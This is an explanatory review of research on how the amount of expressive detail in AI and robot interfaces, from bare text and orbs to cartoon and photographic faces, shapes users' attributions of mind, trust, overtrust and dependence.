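# How the expressive specificity of AI interfaces shapes users' attributions of mind and trust

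## The range of AI interfaces and how perceived mind and trust are defined

Some AI interfaces consist only of a text box. Others add a glowing shape, a cartoon face, a voice, a robot body or a near-photographic person on a screen. These interfaces differ in expressive specificity, which is how much definite detail their face, body, voice, expression and persona give about who or what is speaking. Psychologists and robot designers have long studied how such detail affects people. Do users see more of a mind in an AI system when its design is sparse or when it is detailed? Is this related to misplaced trust or emotional dependence?

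The same reply from the same model can appear in interfaces that differ in how much they specify about the apparent speaker. Suppose a user writes that a job interview went badly, and the system answers, "I'm sorry, that sounds discouraging. Shall we go through the questions that tripped you up?" One interface shows only those two sentences on a white page. Another adds a slowly pulsing orb, a third adds two dots and a short line, and a fourth adds a photographic face of a woman of about forty with a slight frown. The photograph specifies an age, a sex and a mood. The two dots and the line specify only that there is a face, and perhaps its mood if the line curves. The orb indicates only that something is active.

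A text-only interface has no visible expression, but "I'm sorry" still implies a speaker with feelings. When an interface with a face frowns as it says this, a user who concludes that the system felt for them may have been influenced by the frown, the words, or their own wish for sympathy. Much of the difficulty in this field lies in telling these influences apart.

### What "minimal" covers

The bare text, the orb and the two-dot face could all be called minimal, but they leave out different things. The most useful map of these differences comes from the cartoonist Scott McCloud's *Understanding Comics*, which arranges drawn faces in a triangle. *The Art of Designing Robot Faces* (Blow, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2006) adopted the triangle for robots. The realistic corner is a perfect likeness, such as a photograph. Toward the iconic corner, the artist strips away detail but keeps the features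 that carry expression, until little more than an emoticon remains. At the abstract corner, the viewer's attention moves from what the picture means to the picture itself, as with Picasso's cubist portraits or Mondrian's work.

Blow and colleagues placed twenty robots, some of them fictional, on this triangle and called the placements subjective. They put Repliee Q1, a life-size android from Osaka University with silicone skin, near the realistic corner. Near the iconic corner they put Papero, a small household assistant made by the Japanese company NEC. It has almost no facial features, but the bottom curve of its face suggests a smile. Their abstract example is the Dalek, the armoured machine from the television series *Doctor Who*. They expected people to see a realistic face as "someone else" and, often, an abstract one as "something else". They argued this from design theory and did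 not test it. If it is true, it matters a good deal for the orb.

A design can therefore leave out detail in two ways. An iconic design, such as a face reduced to a few features, tells the user little about who is speaking but may convey a mood very clearly. For AI products, an abstract design is one with no face or body, such as a logo, an orb or a moving shape. Bare text is different again, since there is no picture to simplify. *The Big Triangle*, a page on McCloud's website, labels the triangle's corners resemblance, meaning and the picture plane. He offers the scheme partly as a way of relating pictures to written language. It places words beyond the simplest cartoon faces, at the meaning end, so plain text is closer to a two-dot face than to an orb, though most people would not group them that way.

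McCloud also warns that the triangle "isn't a particularly scientific or exact tool" and that it glosses over how viewers interpret what they see. This is a serious limitation for the present question, because the triangle classifies designs well enough but cannot predict how users will interpret them.

### Human-likeness and anthropomorphism

A picture is only one part of expressive specificity. A machine can also resemble a person in how it moves, sounds and converses, and *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) counts all of these as human-like features of a robot, along with a head, a torso and limbs. A machine can easily have some of these features without others. A text-only chatbot, for example, has very human-like conversation but no human-like appearance. Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, cite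 earlier experiments in which people rated a robot more highly when its voice was humanlike than when it was robotic, although its appearance was the same. Expressive specificity also includes what a user learns from a label or an introduction, such as a name, a pronoun or a sentence about what the system can do.

All of these are features of the design, and the term for them is human-likeness, meaning how closely a system's look, voice or behaviour resembles a person's. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human, and people do it to pets, gods and cars as well as machines. Bhatti and Robert, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, criticise robot research for failing to keep the designer's side separate from the user's. The 2026 paper reserves the word "anthropomimesis" for the designer's side. The distinction matters because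 human-likeness and anthropomorphism can move in opposite directions, as they did in one experiment.

Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, showed 99 students a video, about three and a half minutes long, of a robot chatting with a student about its abilities and college football. Half saw Nao, a humanoid robot just under two feet tall, and the rest saw PeopleBot, a five-foot machine without a human form. Both robots used the same script and voice. Before the video, the researchers told each participant either that the robot acted on its own or that a person was controlling it from another room. They expected more anthropomorphism towards the humanoid robot and the autonomous one. Instead, students more readily gave humanlike traits to PeopleBot, and humanlike social qualities to the robot they believed was remotely controlled.

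Crowell and colleagues suggest explanations that make both results less surprising. Nao is small and may have seemed like a toy, and the students who heard about a hidden operator may have been describing the operator. Even so, changing the description altered the ratings while the picture stayed the same, so any experiment that varies a face and a description together will have trouble separating their effects.

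### Agency and experience

Mind attribution, the part of anthropomorphism that matters most here, means judging or treating something as having mental states, such as emotions, intentions and thoughts. For example, a user who thinks a chatbot will be hurt if the conversation ends has attributed a mind to it, while a user who only calls it "she" has anthropomorphised it but not necessarily attributed a mind to it.

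Researchers long treated perceived mind as a single quantity, with stones at the bottom and adult humans at the top. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested this assumption with an online survey comparing 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a robot. Respondents to each survey answered one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The surveys covered 18 mental capacities, and the analysis used 2,399 completed surveys. The researchers averaged the answers for each character and ran a principal components analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements.

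Perceived mind had two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, included eleven capacities and accounted for 88% of the variance. Hunger, fear and pain were the most closely tied to it. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, included seven capacities (self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought) and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

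The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. This suggests that AI interface designs that raise perceived agency might make users more willing to take advice or lay blame, while designs that raise perceived experience might make users more likely to feel guilty about logging off.

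The robot in the survey was Kismet, an expressive robot head built at MIT. Broadbent and colleagues report that respondents attributed very little experience and a moderate amount of agency to Kismet, less of both than to a human adult. The dead woman was the character closest to Kismet on the two dimensions. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, describe a striking "experience gap" between humans and machines. The usual summary is now that people think robots can do things but cannot feel.

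The summary rests on a single robot, Kismet, which stood for all machines and was presented to respondents through a photograph and a short text. The text, which appears in the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), calls Kismet one of a new class of "sociable" robots, refers to it as "his", and describes it as perceiving social signals and responding with gaze, facial expression and babbling. This description may account for some of the agency that people saw in Kismet. Gray and Wegner also ran a check in which 28 people rated how well words for agency and experience characterise typical computers and typical humans. Humans averaged 7.20 on an eleven-point scale and computers 1.26, and the difference was no wider for experience than for agency. The sample was small and the question differed slightly from the one asked about Kismet, but the result leaves open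 whether people see ordinary computers as agents without feelings or as having almost no mind at all.

Communication, memory and emotion recognition all fall under agency, and a current chatbot displays something like all three in its first few replies, regardless of the picture beside the text. Consciousness was tied almost equally to both dimensions (0.71 for experience, 0.69 for agency), but the short questionnaire that Broadbent and colleagues used, with three items for each dimension, counts it under experience. Studies that add all the items into one "mind" score do not distinguish agency from experience.

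### When people anthropomorphise

The most widely used account of when people attribute minds to nonhuman agents is the three-factor theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out in *On seeing human* (2007). The first factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they apply that knowledge to a thing when something about it brings the knowledge to mind and the knowledge seems to fit. The other two factors are effectance motivation, which is the wish to understand and predict what an agent will do, and sociality motivation, which is the need for company.

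Elicited agent knowledge should lead users to anthropomorphise detailed designs more, because a photographic face, a natural voice or a human gait gives them many more reasons to think of a person than an orb does. For this reason, Crowell and colleagues expected their humanoid robot to draw more anthropomorphism than PeopleBot.

The two motives are harder to place because users have them before they see any interface. When an agent is hard to predict, people want more strongly to predict it. Crowell and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a video of two dogs and were more likely to attribute humanlike qualities to the less predictable one. A sparse interface offers few hints about what the system can do or will do next, so users could have a greater need for a human model to make sense of it. A lonely person searches for social connection and, on this theory, will invent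 it where necessary. They may need very little from the design, and a sparse design has the advantage that nothing in it contradicts the companion they have in mind.

This inference goes beyond what the theory states. The opposite inference is also possible, since a detailed face might better satisfy the need for company, and an expressive one might make a system easier to predict. Elicited knowledge does not depend on pictures, since a fluent apology in plain text also brings human beings to mind. Under the theory, detail could raise anthropomorphism by one route and sparseness by another without contradiction. The net effect could then differ between a curious user and a lonely one.

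The motives may also point towards different kinds of mind. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, asked 224 Americans to imagine working for a government agency that had to deal with an enemy country. Some were asked to predict what the country would do, and others to befriend it. All then divided $100 million between task forces studying the country's capacity for planned, purposeful action and task forces studying its capacity for emotion and feeling. The prediction group put about $66 million into studying planned action, and the befriending group put in about $60 million. The difference is real but modest, both groups gave more to the study of planning than of feeling, and the experiment concerned countries rather than AI systems. If the pattern carries over, people who use an AI system to get work done will attend mainly to its competence and plans,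 and those who use it for company will attend somewhat more to what it might feel.

### Trust, reliance, overtrust and dependence

Judging whether seeing a mind in a system harms anyone requires four more terms, which people tend to merge in everyday speech.

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on an AI adviser, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is how much the user actually follows the adviser's answers. One user might rate her trust at six out of seven and follow the adviser on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Another might rate his at three and also follow it 90 times, because he has no time to check the answers. Trust ratings are therefore an uncertain guide to reliance.

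Overtrust is trust or reliance greater than the adviser's actual reliability warrants. Whether reliance is excessive depends partly on how well the user would do alone. Suppose an adviser answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the user would get only 60 right by herself, always following the adviser is sensible because it raises her score to 70. If she would get 80 right by herself, always following it lowers her score by ten. The stakes matter too. If acting on a correct answer earns her £1 and acting on a wrong one costs her £3, following the adviser on all 100 questions will lose her £20 on average (70 gains of £1 against 30 losses of £3). But if something about the interface has led her to believe that the adviser is right 90% of the time, she will expect to make £60 and will follow its advice.

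Dependence is a pattern of use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other relationships or their own judgement. It has no fixed relation to accuracy. If an AI adviser were right 99% of the time, overtrust would hardly be a concern, but a user might still become unable to decide anything without asking it, or stop calling the friend she used to ask. A companion chatbot that never gives advice could produce dependence in someone who judges its reliability accurately. A safeguard against overtrust may therefore do nothing to prevent dependence, and vice versa.

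### Four competing views

Researchers and designers have defended four answers to the question of what expressive specificity does. The first is that users attribute more mind to an interface as it gains humanlike detail, so a photographic face should draw the most attribution and bare text the least. The second is nearly the opposite, that a sparse design leaves gaps which users fill from their own expectations and needs, as McCloud thought readers do with simple cartoon faces. The third, which has roots in work on the uncanny valley (the unease that almost-human figures can cause), is that the effect depends on whether a system's look matches its behaviour. The fourth is that the picture matters little compared with the words, the voice and what users have heard about the system before they use it.

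## The view that more humanlike detail makes people see more mind

Because people can't observe other minds directly, they infer what others think and feel from faces, voices and movements. They get most of their practice with other people. According to the first of the four views, a machine with eyes, skin and a moving mouth prompts the same inferences, even in users who know it is a machine.

The view draws on the three-factor theory's idea of elicited agent knowledge. Neuroscientists have a similar idea, the "like-me" hypothesis, which Jastrzab Binney, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) call influential in *Beyond human-likeness*. It holds that the more human an agent looks, the more readily it engages the brain networks people use to understand one another. If this is right, making a machine's face more human while keeping its words, voice and task the same should raise ratings of both agency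 and experience, and in the simplest version of the view they rise steadily.

### One robot with three faces

Broadbent and colleagues came close to that test. Thirty students and staff at the University of Auckland each met a PeopleBot healthcare robot three times. Each time the robot came into the room, introduced itself, talked the participant through putting on a blood-pressure cuff, gave the reading and left. Only the screen changed between meetings. In one meeting it showed a three-dimensional face built from a photograph of a male student, with lips that moved in time with the speech. In another it showed the same face with silver metallic skin and blank holes for eyes. In a third it showed only the words "healthcare robot".

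After each meeting, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on three agency items (thinking, recognising emotions, communicating) and three experience items (pleasure, pain, consciousness). The humanlike face was rated clearly higher than the blank screen on both agency and experience. The silver face was also rated higher than the blank screen, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.049 for agency and 0.022 for experience). The humanlike face was not rated significantly higher than the silver one on either (p = 0.26 and 0.07).

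This is good evidence that people see more mind in a robot with a face than in one without, and weaker evidence that a more human face increases the effect. Thirty people are too few to detect a small difference between two faces. Participants also rated the humanlike face only 49 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 39 for the silver face and 22 for the blank screen. They knew the researchers wanted to find out which robot people preferred, so they had a reason to compare the three. Still, the robot said and did the same things every time, so its script and voice can't explain the difference between a face and no face. Ratings of trustworthiness were almost the same for all three.

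### Eyes, mouths and heads

Broadbent's silver face differed from the humanlike one in both skin and eyes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster isolated the effect of eyes in a 2026 study in *Consciousness and Cognition*, described in Dolan's *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (2026). They used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, some with eyes and some without. Two hundred adults each saw 24 pictures and answered four questions about every robot, such as whether it could act with self-control or experience fear. Robots with eyes scored higher on both agency and experience. According to Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025), the result held for adult and childlike robots and for eyes on a screen or set into the face, although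 eyes raised the scores of childlike robots more.

In a second experiment, 100 other adults quickly sorted pictures and words. People tend to pair two categories faster when they associate them, and these participants were faster to pair robots that had eyes with words for high agency or experience. Hietanen takes this to mean that eyes affect mind perception at an early, preconscious stage. The speed test makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But someone can quickly associate eyes with "emotional" without believing that a particular robot has emotions.

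The comparison may also overstate what eyes add. A humanoid face without eyes looks as if something is missing, and some of the difference could be a reaction to that absence. Dolan reports a hint of this among people very interested in new technology. For them, the lack of eyes weakened the robots' association with feeling even more, and the researchers suggest that the blank face disrupted an expectation. An orb has no place where eyes ought to be, so it should not provoke the same reaction.

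Eyes can also affect how people see an object that has no face. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, displayed eyes on the top surface of a small cube-shaped robot that moved around irregularly. People gave it higher ratings for being alive, having intentions and moving under its own power when the eyes were at the front, relative to its direction of travel, than when they were at the back or to one side. The cube had eyes in every case, so the ratings depended on whether it seemed to be looking where it was going. This fits an explanation Dolan mentions for the effect of eyes, that people assume a mind wherever they see attention directed at something.

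If people rely heavily on the eyes when attributing a mind, the rest of the face may matter less. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* supports this with an experiment in which eye contact had a similar effect on how communicative humanlike agents and robots seemed. The robots had eyes built like human ones, though, and earlier studies with cruder robot eyes did find differences between humans and robots.

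Mazerant-Dubois, van Berlo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Human nature in a virtual world*. They asked 213 people to create a total of 417 avatars and rate them for agency and experience, then coded each avatar for its human features. Sensory features such as eyes and skin were associated with higher ratings on both dimensions, more strongly than limbs were. But because the participants designed the avatars themselves, the human features may not have caused the ratings. Someone who wanted a character with feelings may have given it expressive eyes. Robot avatars also matched human ones on agency, and animal and fantasy avatars matched human ones on experience, which does not fit a simple scale of human-likeness.

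Kalegina, Schroeder and colleagues (2018) did the most detailed work on separate facial features, in *Characterizing the Design Space of Rendered Robot Faces*. They catalogued 157 robots with faces on screens and drew a simple face from the most common features, including plain eyes with pupils and a smiling mouth. They made 16 variants that each changed one thing, and 50 people rated all 17 faces. On a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike, the simple face scored 3.02. Adding a nose raised this to 3.74, and adding hair, eyebrows, ears or irises raised it to between 3.56 and 3.72. Removing the mouth lowered it to 1.76, and removing the pupils lowered it to 2.00. One participant said the missing mouth made the robot seem "very unemotional".

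Removing a basic feature therefore changed ratings of human-likeness more than adding an extra one did. Kalegina and colleagues point out that the mouthless face may have been rated lower because it appeared among 16 smiling ones, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. They also asked only about human-likeness, not whether the robot could think or feel.

Human-likeness is also distinct from detail. In another survey, the same researchers had 50 people rate 12 existing robot faces. Ratings of human-likeness generally rose with detail and realism, but the most detailed face, a robot receptionist called Valerie, scored 3.12, while a slightly less detailed service robot, FURo-D, scored 4.30. The researchers suggest that FURo-D looked like a person in a helmet, whereas Valerie looked like a picture of a head floating on a large screen.

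There is less evidence on head shape. Broadbent and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the shape of a robot's head affected how knowledgeable and sociable people thought the robot was. But in an experiment with blended faces, covering a robot's wiring with a smooth shell and giving it an oval face hardly changed how much mind people saw in it.

### A threshold near the human end

That experiment is the main reason to doubt that perceived mind rises steadily with human-likeness. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, started with pictures of a mechanical-looking robot head (EDDIE, from the Technical University of Munich), a humanoid robot head (made by Meka Robotics) and a human head. Morphing software blended the mechanical head into the humanoid one, and the humanoid one into the human, in steps of 10%. In an online survey, 160 people rated every image from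 1 to 7 on five questions, including whether the face looked as if it had a mind and whether the agent would feel pain if it tripped and fell on hard ground.

Ratings stayed almost flat from the mechanical head to the humanoid one and a little beyond, and began to climb only when the face was about 25% human. Martini and colleagues described this with two straight lines that meet at a bend. On the question about having a mind, ratings rose by 0.03 points per 10% step before the bend and by 0.44 after it.

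A second survey, with 158 people, used half as many images and 39 questions covering eight kinds of mental state. The ratings followed the same curve, but the bend came at about 50% human. Within each survey, it came at roughly the same place for every mental state. Martini and colleagues concluded that people first decide whether a face belongs to something that could have a mind, and that further human details affect how much it seems to think or feel only if they decide it could.

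Their data support a curve more firmly than a sharp threshold. The researchers compared models using a score that rewards close fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better. In the first survey, the two lines scored 73.8 and a smooth quadratic curve scored 74.1, practically a tie. A single straight line did far worse, at 232.5. The second survey favoured the two lines, by 74.3 to 142.0, but used only 11 images. The bend also moved from 25% to 50% when the questions and the number of images changed, so the results don't give designers a particular percentage to rely on.

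Martini and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that they never blended the mechanical head directly with the human one, because the intermediate images would not have looked like agents. The first half of their scale turns one robot into another, and only the second half adds a person, so the bend may result from how they built the images. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the bend came some way after the two halves join. They also cite an earlier experiment by Looser and Wheatley, who morphed puppets into people and found a similar threshold towards the human end. Viewers in that experiment got more information from the eyes than from the nose or skin.

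Broadbent and colleagues found that even a silver face raised perceived mind, but they compared it with a screen that had no face. Every image in the morphing experiment had a face, so the flat stretch there need not contradict their finding. Both results are consistent with perceived mind rising when a face first appears, changing little from one robot face to another, and rising again as the face becomes nearly human. None of these studies tested the whole range.

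### Whether appearance affects agency or experience

The experiments with a face display and with eyes found higher ratings of both experience and agency. In an earlier experiment, Gray and Wegner showed people a video of the robot Kaspar either from the front, where its humanlike face was visible, or from behind, where its machinery was. Broadbent and colleagues report that viewers of the front attributed more experience to the robot but about the same agency. The questionnaires may explain part of the disagreement. Two of Broadbent's three agency items were communicating and recognising emotions, and a face with moving lips suggests both abilities.

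The morphing surveys tracked many mental states across the same images. In the second survey, the fully mechanical head started at 2.71 for cognitive skills, such as learning, and at 1.61 for emotions. Beyond the bend, each 20% step towards the human face added 1.39 points for cognitive skills and 1.89 for emotions. About two and a half steps remain between the bend and the human photograph, so emotions would gain roughly 1.2 points on cognitive skills, slightly more than the initial gap of 1.1. People attributed some thinking and very little feeling to a robot's face, but this difference disappeared with a human face.

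Kalegina and colleagues' ratings of 12 existing robot faces suggest the same thing, if perceived intelligence is a rough proxy for agency. Average ratings of human-likeness ranged from 1.50 to 4.30, but those of intelligence ranged only from 3.16 to 3.98. Gongzi, the robot rated second most intelligent, was among the three rated least humanlike. Many people also thought it looked angry, and several suggested it for security work.

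Humanlike detail therefore seems to raise perceived experience more reliably than perceived agency. This is plausible because people have long had faceless machines that calculate and plan, but everything they know to feel pain has a body.

### What this predicts for an orb, a cartoon and a photograph

On this view, people should attribute the least mind to an orb, especially the capacity to feel. The closest evidence is from Broadbent's robot with words on its screen, although that robot also had a wheeled body and came into the room. Richer colours or a more intricate surface should make no difference, because that added detail isn't humanlike. Eyes probably would make a difference, particularly if they turned towards whatever the orb was responding to.

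A cartoon face should get most of its effect from its first few features. Two eyes and a mouth are enough to make it a face, and Kalegina and colleagues' results suggest that leaving one of them out would weaken the effect more than adding a nose would strengthen it. If the flat stretch in the morphing surveys applies to cartoons, a character with shading and eyelashes would seem to have hardly more mind than two dots and a line. Whether it applies is uncertain, because a cartoon simplifies a human face instead of blending it with a machine's, so nobody can say what percentage human it is.

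On this view, users would attribute by far the most mind to a photographic face, and small changes to that face should matter more than large changes to a cartoon. Glassy eyes or plastic skin might push it back towards the flat part of the curve. Replacing a cartoon with a photograph should also affect users' beliefs about what the system feels more than their beliefs about what it can do. In the example of the failed job interview, "I'm sorry" would seem more sincere from the photographic woman than from the two dots and a line, while the suggestion to go through the hard questions would seem about equally clever from either.

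### Looks and sociable behaviour

These predictions assume that appearance has an effect on its own. Jastrzab Binney and colleagues tested whether appearance affects the brain's response to an opponent in a game, and found some evidence that behaviour matters as much. In a brain scanner, 42 men played rock-paper-scissors against a woman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot and a computer algorithm. The humanoid robot had a head, torso, arms and hands. The mechanical one had expressive eyes but no other human features. Short videos showed the opponent before and after each series of games, but the screen looked the same during play for every opponent. The researchers also fixed the wins and losses so that no opponent was more successful than another.

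The researchers focused on the mentalising network, a set of brain regions people use when thinking about other minds. Before the experiment, they registered a prediction that activity there would rise in order from the algorithm to the mechanical robot, the humanoid robot and the human. A test for a linear trend supported this prediction in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain.

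The trend is weaker evidence about the robots than it appears, because the response to the human alone could produce it. Such a test might give the four opponents weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the human at 3, then multiply each response by its weight and add up the results. If the brain responded at a level of 1 to the human and 0 to all three machines, the total would be 3, a positive trend, even though the robots' looks made no difference. The direct comparisons were close to that pattern. In these regions, responses to the two robots did not differ significantly from each other or from the response to the algorithm during play. The response to the human mostly did differ from the others, although in the right temporoparietal junction it was not significantly different from the response to the algorithm. Activity in the network also did not rise above its resting level. The researchers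 think this may be because the game was too demanding or because people at rest in a scanner already think about other people.

Jastrzab Binney and colleagues then tried ranking the mechanical robot above the humanoid one, because participants had found it more fun and more competitive. When it lost, the mechanical robot pouted, slammed its forklift on the table and drove in circles, while the humanoid one lowered its arms and shook its head. The new order, which the researchers called socialness, gave a numerically stronger trend than the order based on human-likeness. They had not planned this analysis, and responses to the two robots did not differ significantly, so the result is only a promising idea for another experiment. Even then, the mechanical robot's expressive eyes would make it hard to attribute any effect to its behaviour alone.

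An experiment with a single robot avoids that difficulty because the robot's looks stay the same. *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (2025) used temporal binding, the tendency to judge the delay between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it was. Psychologists treat this as an indirect sign that someone perceives agency. People who watched a simple toy robot act showed the effect. In the second experiment, it depended on whether they had first played a social game with the robot, and it was weaker in people who had dealt with the robot as a mechanism. How people have interacted with a machine can therefore change how much agency they see in it, even when it has almost no human detail.

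In Crowell and colleagues' experiment, students ranked humanlike traits higher for PeopleBot than for the humanoid Nao, but this is weaker evidence against the view than it appears. The students ranked 14 adjectives by how well they fitted the robot. Seven were humanlike traits, such as "thoughtful" and "jealous", and seven were behavioural, such as "agile" and "energetic". Moving one group up the ranking moves the other down, so Nao's humanlike traits could have ranked lower simply because students thought its arms and legs made it more agile. The behavioural group also included "fearful", although fear is one of the capacities most closely tied to experience.

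The students also marked each adjective true or false on a checklist, where one answer did not limit another. The robot's appearance made no significant difference to their answers on the human adjectives, although they found Nao significantly more expressive than PeopleBot. Because the expected rise in anthropomorphism did not appear on either list, the experiment counts against the prediction that a human shape reliably raises it. The experiment does not show that a human shape lowers mind attribution.

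### Still images and brief meetings

In most of these studies, people had little besides appearance to judge by. The morphing, eye and screen-face experiments used still pictures. Crowell's students watched a video, and the men in the scanner saw their opponents only in short clips. Broadbent's participants met a real robot, but it mainly gave instructions about a blood-pressure cuff.

After ten minutes, by contrast, a chatbot user may have read several thousand words that suggest memory, reasoning and sympathy, while the picture beside them has stayed the same. The experiments probably overstate how much a face would add here, particularly for agency, which the text already displays. A chatbot's words are weaker evidence that it can feel pain than that it can plan, so a face's effect on perceived experience might last longer, but none of these experiments tested this.

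Martini and colleagues warn that people may perceive a robot's mind differently when they interact with it directly than when they look at its picture. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) lends this warning some support. The way researchers described a robot and the way it behaved influenced mind perception in virtual settings, but these results did not recur when people met the robot in the real world. The experiments concerned descriptions and behaviour, so they do not refute the findings about faces, most of which have not yet been tested in real-world encounters.

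## The view that sparse designs invite people to imagine more

Supporters of the second view expect users to imagine the details that a sparse design leaves out. A photograph of a woman of about forty shows one particular person, while a face made of two dots and a line could be a child, an old man or the person looking at it. Supporters think that imagining these details may give users a richer or more personal idea of who is speaking than a detailed design would.

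The idea comes from McCloud, and Blow and colleagues restate it in two parts. First, a simple face can represent more people than a detailed one, which is why readers identify more easily with Charlie Brown than with Marilyn Monroe. Second, McCloud argues that people picture their own face as a simple cartoon but see everyone else's in full detail, so a simple drawing resembles a reader's image of themselves while a detailed one looks like somebody else.

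Blow and colleagues based another argument on how infants learn faces. Newborns seem to notice two round blobs above a horizontal line, and over the following months they become tuned to the faces around them. A generic robot face might then give people more scope to project onto it the faces they have known. This was speculation, but Blow's team designed Kaspar partly around it. Kaspar is the child-sized robot that Gray and Wegner later showed to people from the front and from behind. Its face is the rubber mask of a resuscitation doll, and Blow's team kept the detail low so that people could make it "at least partially, what we want it to be". They also wanted its expression to seem to change with the viewing angle, as a Japanese Noh mask's does.

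The higher experience ratings for Kaspar's face can't decide between the first two views, because nobody in that experiment saw a more detailed face.

A bigger difficulty in applying McCloud's idea to AI is that users who identify with a robot might attribute less of a separate mind to it. Blow and colleagues suggest that a robot with a simple face might become an extension of its owner, like a car whose driver says "He hit me!" after a collision, or a cane whose tip a person feels as if it were part of their own body. People don't think of a cane as having a mind, but a user who tells a chatbot about a failed job interview needs to imagine somebody else listening. The version of the view that matters for AI is therefore broader than McCloud's and includes any traits or feelings that users supply, whether or not they resemble the user's own.

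McCloud's argument also doesn't support the claim that an orb invites people to imagine more, because it concerns iconic faces. Blow and colleagues list limited identification among the disadvantages of abstract faces. If users project a mind onto an orb, they must do so for some reason other than its resemblance to their own face.

### Whether people see themselves in simple faces

Lia Kendall, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, tested McCloud's claim that people see themselves in simple cartoon faces. The first two of the eight experiments in Kendall's *The processing of cartoony and photorealistic faces* (2019) found no evidence for it. Participants also associated themselves more strongly with photographs of themselves than with drawings. If people carried a cartoon of their own face in their heads, the drawings should have produced the stronger association.

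Two laboratory experiments are not conclusive. McCloud was writing about comics, where a reader may follow a character for hundreds of pages, and identification could grow out of the story. But there is now evidence against the claim that a simple face produces identification by itself, and for robots only design theory supports that claim.

Kendall's other finding was that people read expressions more easily on simple faces. In the experiment that shows this best, students saw faces for between 17 and 67 milliseconds and had to say whether each was disgusted, happy, shocked or neutral (Kendall, Raffaelli and colleagues, 2016, *Iconic faces are not real faces*). The faces were photographs, drawings traced from photographs, or cartoons with little more than eyes and a mouth. At 17 milliseconds, the 47 students in the analysis recognised 90% of the happy cartoons but only 17% of the happy photographs,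 fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. They probably chose "neutral" when they had seen too little, since they were right about 53% of the neutral photographs. At 67 milliseconds, they recognised 97% of the happy cartoons and 83% of the happy photographs.

The students recognized expressions more accurately in cartoons than in photographs at every exposure, but simplicity explains only part of this advantage. When the researchers gave the cartoons a grey skin tone, which lowered the contrast, accuracy for happy faces at the shortest exposure fell from 90% to 54%. The photographs also showed eight different people for each expression, while the eight cartoons differed only in small shifts of the features, so the students saw less variety in the cartoons.

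This finding counts against the projection view. If viewers were filling a simple face with their own feelings, they should disagree about what it expresses, but they agreed more about the cartoons than about the photographs. A blank face should leave the most room for projection, yet at 67 milliseconds the students correctly called the neutral cartoon neutral 96% of the time. The task did ask for a correct answer from a list of four, which discourages imaginative readings, but the result still shows that a few lines can convey a mood very precisely.

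If two dots and a downturned line accompany "I'm sorry, that sounds discouraging", a designer has drawn the sadness, so the user hasn't imagined it. The user may still imagine whose sadness it is and whether it has anything to do with them.

### Moving shapes and simple robots

The classic evidence for abstract designs comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), in which undergraduate women watched a film about two and a half minutes long. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The researchers asked 34 of the women simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The exception gave a geometrical account, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the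 end.

A second group of 36 was told to interpret the shapes as people and then answered questions about them. Thirty-five (97%) called the large triangle aggressive or used similar words, such as "angry" or "bully". Thirty-three (92%) said the disc went into the house because it was afraid or wanted protection. They agreed less about who the shapes were. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman. One woman saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late, and another saw a witch trying to catch them.

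The uniform answers are hard to explain as projection, because Heider and Simmel traced them to particular movements. For instance, the large triangle hits the small one more often than it is hit, and keeps hitting the small one when it is motionless against the wall. Anyone who sees this as a fight will see the large triangle as the aggressor. But nothing in the film indicates sex, age or family relationships, and for those details the women drew on stories they knew. Twenty-two of the 36 described the disc as female.

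Heider and Simmel then played the film backwards to another 44 women. All but two still described human actions, although the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of person each shape was. Their stories differed far more. In one, a man struggles with Fate, Woman and Evil; in another, a prisoner escapes his executioner; and in a third, parents quarrel over a child. The researchers thought these interpretations involved "presumably, more projection". This was their impression, because they judged the answers too varied to analyse numerically.

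The impression matters because the shapes were equally plain in both directions. Only the movements changed, and in reverse they fitted together less well as causes and effects. Greater ambiguity alone seems to have been enough to make viewers invent more. If so, predicting how much users will project onto an interface means considering how easily they can tell what is going on from its behaviour, as well as how much detail it has.

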